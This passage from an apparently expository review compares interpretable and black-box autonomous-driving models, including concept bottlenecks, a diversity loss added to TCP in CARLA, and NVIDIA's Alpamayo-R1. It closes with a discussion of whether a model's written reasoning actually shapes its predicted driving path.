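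The video black box was far better than all the other models. Iorio considers it unfair to compare it with the bottlenecks, which decide from the concepts of a single moment. Part of its advantage may also be trivial, because the actions describe what the car is doing, and eight successive frames show whether it is moving. Still, a carmaker would be choosing between a black box with 94 percent accuracy and a bottleneck with 66 percent. As future work, Iorio proposes a bottleneck that receives the concepts of all eight moments, which would show how much of the difference is due to explanation. The video bottleneck of Karuppasamy and colleagues comes closest to such a test. It was slightly less accurate than the same network without a bottleneck in one case and more accurate in another.

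### Tests in which the model drives

In every test so far, the model only labels recorded images or clips, so it can score well and still drive badly. F1 counts running a red light no more heavily than missing an optional lane change. The tests also don't capture how errors can build up when a model drives, because a small steering error changes what the camera records next.

Only a few tests of models with readable concepts involve actual driving. Sauer and colleagues' affordance model completed far more of the hardest trips in a new simulated town than a model that imitated driving directly from images. CW-Net drove almost as well as leading planners on nuPlan. But both systems relied on more than concepts, since the affordance model had a hand-designed controller and CW-Net started from a planner that could already drive.

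Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, report a larger gain from a different kind of interpretability. They started from TCP, an end-to-end model that drives in the CARLA simulator with one front camera. Inside such a network are many feature maps, grids that show where in the image a feature is active. They added a loss that rewards the maps for being active in different places:

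diversity loss = −(sum over all positions of the largest value that any map has there)

Suppose two maps each cover two positions. If both maps have the values 0.9 and 0.1, the largest values at the two positions are 0.9 and 0.1, and the loss is −1.0. If the second map has 0.1 and 0.9 instead, both largest values are 0.9, and the loss is −1.8. Training minimizes the loss, so it favors maps that divide the image between them.

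CARLA's driving score measures how much of the route the car completes, with a penalty for collisions and traffic violations. On routes through two towns that were not in the training data, the score rose from 53.1 to 61.9, and route completion rose from 88 to 98 percent. The score's standard deviation over five runs was 3.0 for TCP and 1.4 for the new model. On CARLA's public leaderboard, which uses secret routes, the score rose from 58.6 to 70.7. Red-light violations and collisions with fixed objects became rarer in both tests. Stop-sign violations rose from 0.09 to 0.14 per kilometer on the first set of routes, which Mirzaie and Rosenhahn attribute to the new model's higher speed.

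The baseline's score is again uncertain. The original TCP paper reports a driving score of 69, another group's reproduction scored 48, and Mirzaie and Rosenhahn's own scored about 58. This 21-point range is larger than the 12-point gain on the leaderboard. The comparison with their own reproduction is the fairest, since the same laboratory trained both models on the same data. But the five runs appear to be repeated drives, not repeated training, so the standard deviations don't show how much retraining would change the result.

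The model also has no named concepts, so the case for its interpretability rests on saliency maps. In the first test town, the highlighted regions covered 30 percent of the area of relevant objects such as pedestrians and traffic lights, compared with 9 percent for TCP. In both models, only 2 percent of the highlighted area fell on those objects. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn conclude that better interpretability goes together with safer driving, but the new loss may well have caused both changes without either causing the other. The experiment is good evidence that varied features help a car drive, but it doesn't test what happens when a decision has to pass through named concepts.

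### Models that write out their reasoning

In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA describe a driving model that writes a short explanation, then uses it with camera images and the car's past motion to predict the car's path for about the next six seconds. The researchers argue that most reasoning data for driving is too vague to be useful because it gives advice such as "be cautious" or cites irrelevant causes such as sunny weather. Their training texts link something visible in the scene to a specific decision. Compared with a version that predicts only paths, the model planned up to 12 percent more accurately in difficult cases. In simulation, it left the road 35 percent less often and had 25 percent fewer close encounters with other road users.

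These gains, some of which come from tests in which the model drives, suggest that reasoning in text need not make driving worse. They don't establish that the improvement comes from writing the text before each decision. The reasoning texts are also extra training labels, so they could improve the model in the same way as the explanation labels in Xu and colleagues' network. One could separate the two effects by training a model on the texts and then letting it drive without writing any. The 12 percent is the largest improvement, not the average.

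Further training raised the agreement between the text and the path by 37 percent. A text can agree with a path without influencing it, because the model can derive both from the same images. A test for influence has to change the text and leave the images alone. When Manalu and colleagues did this, the paths changed much less than when they blanked the cameras. *More Than Meets the Eye?* found that models trained without the written reasoning planned almost as well. In the models these two studies tested, the text therefore seems to have barely lowered accuracy partly because the decision hardly depended on it.
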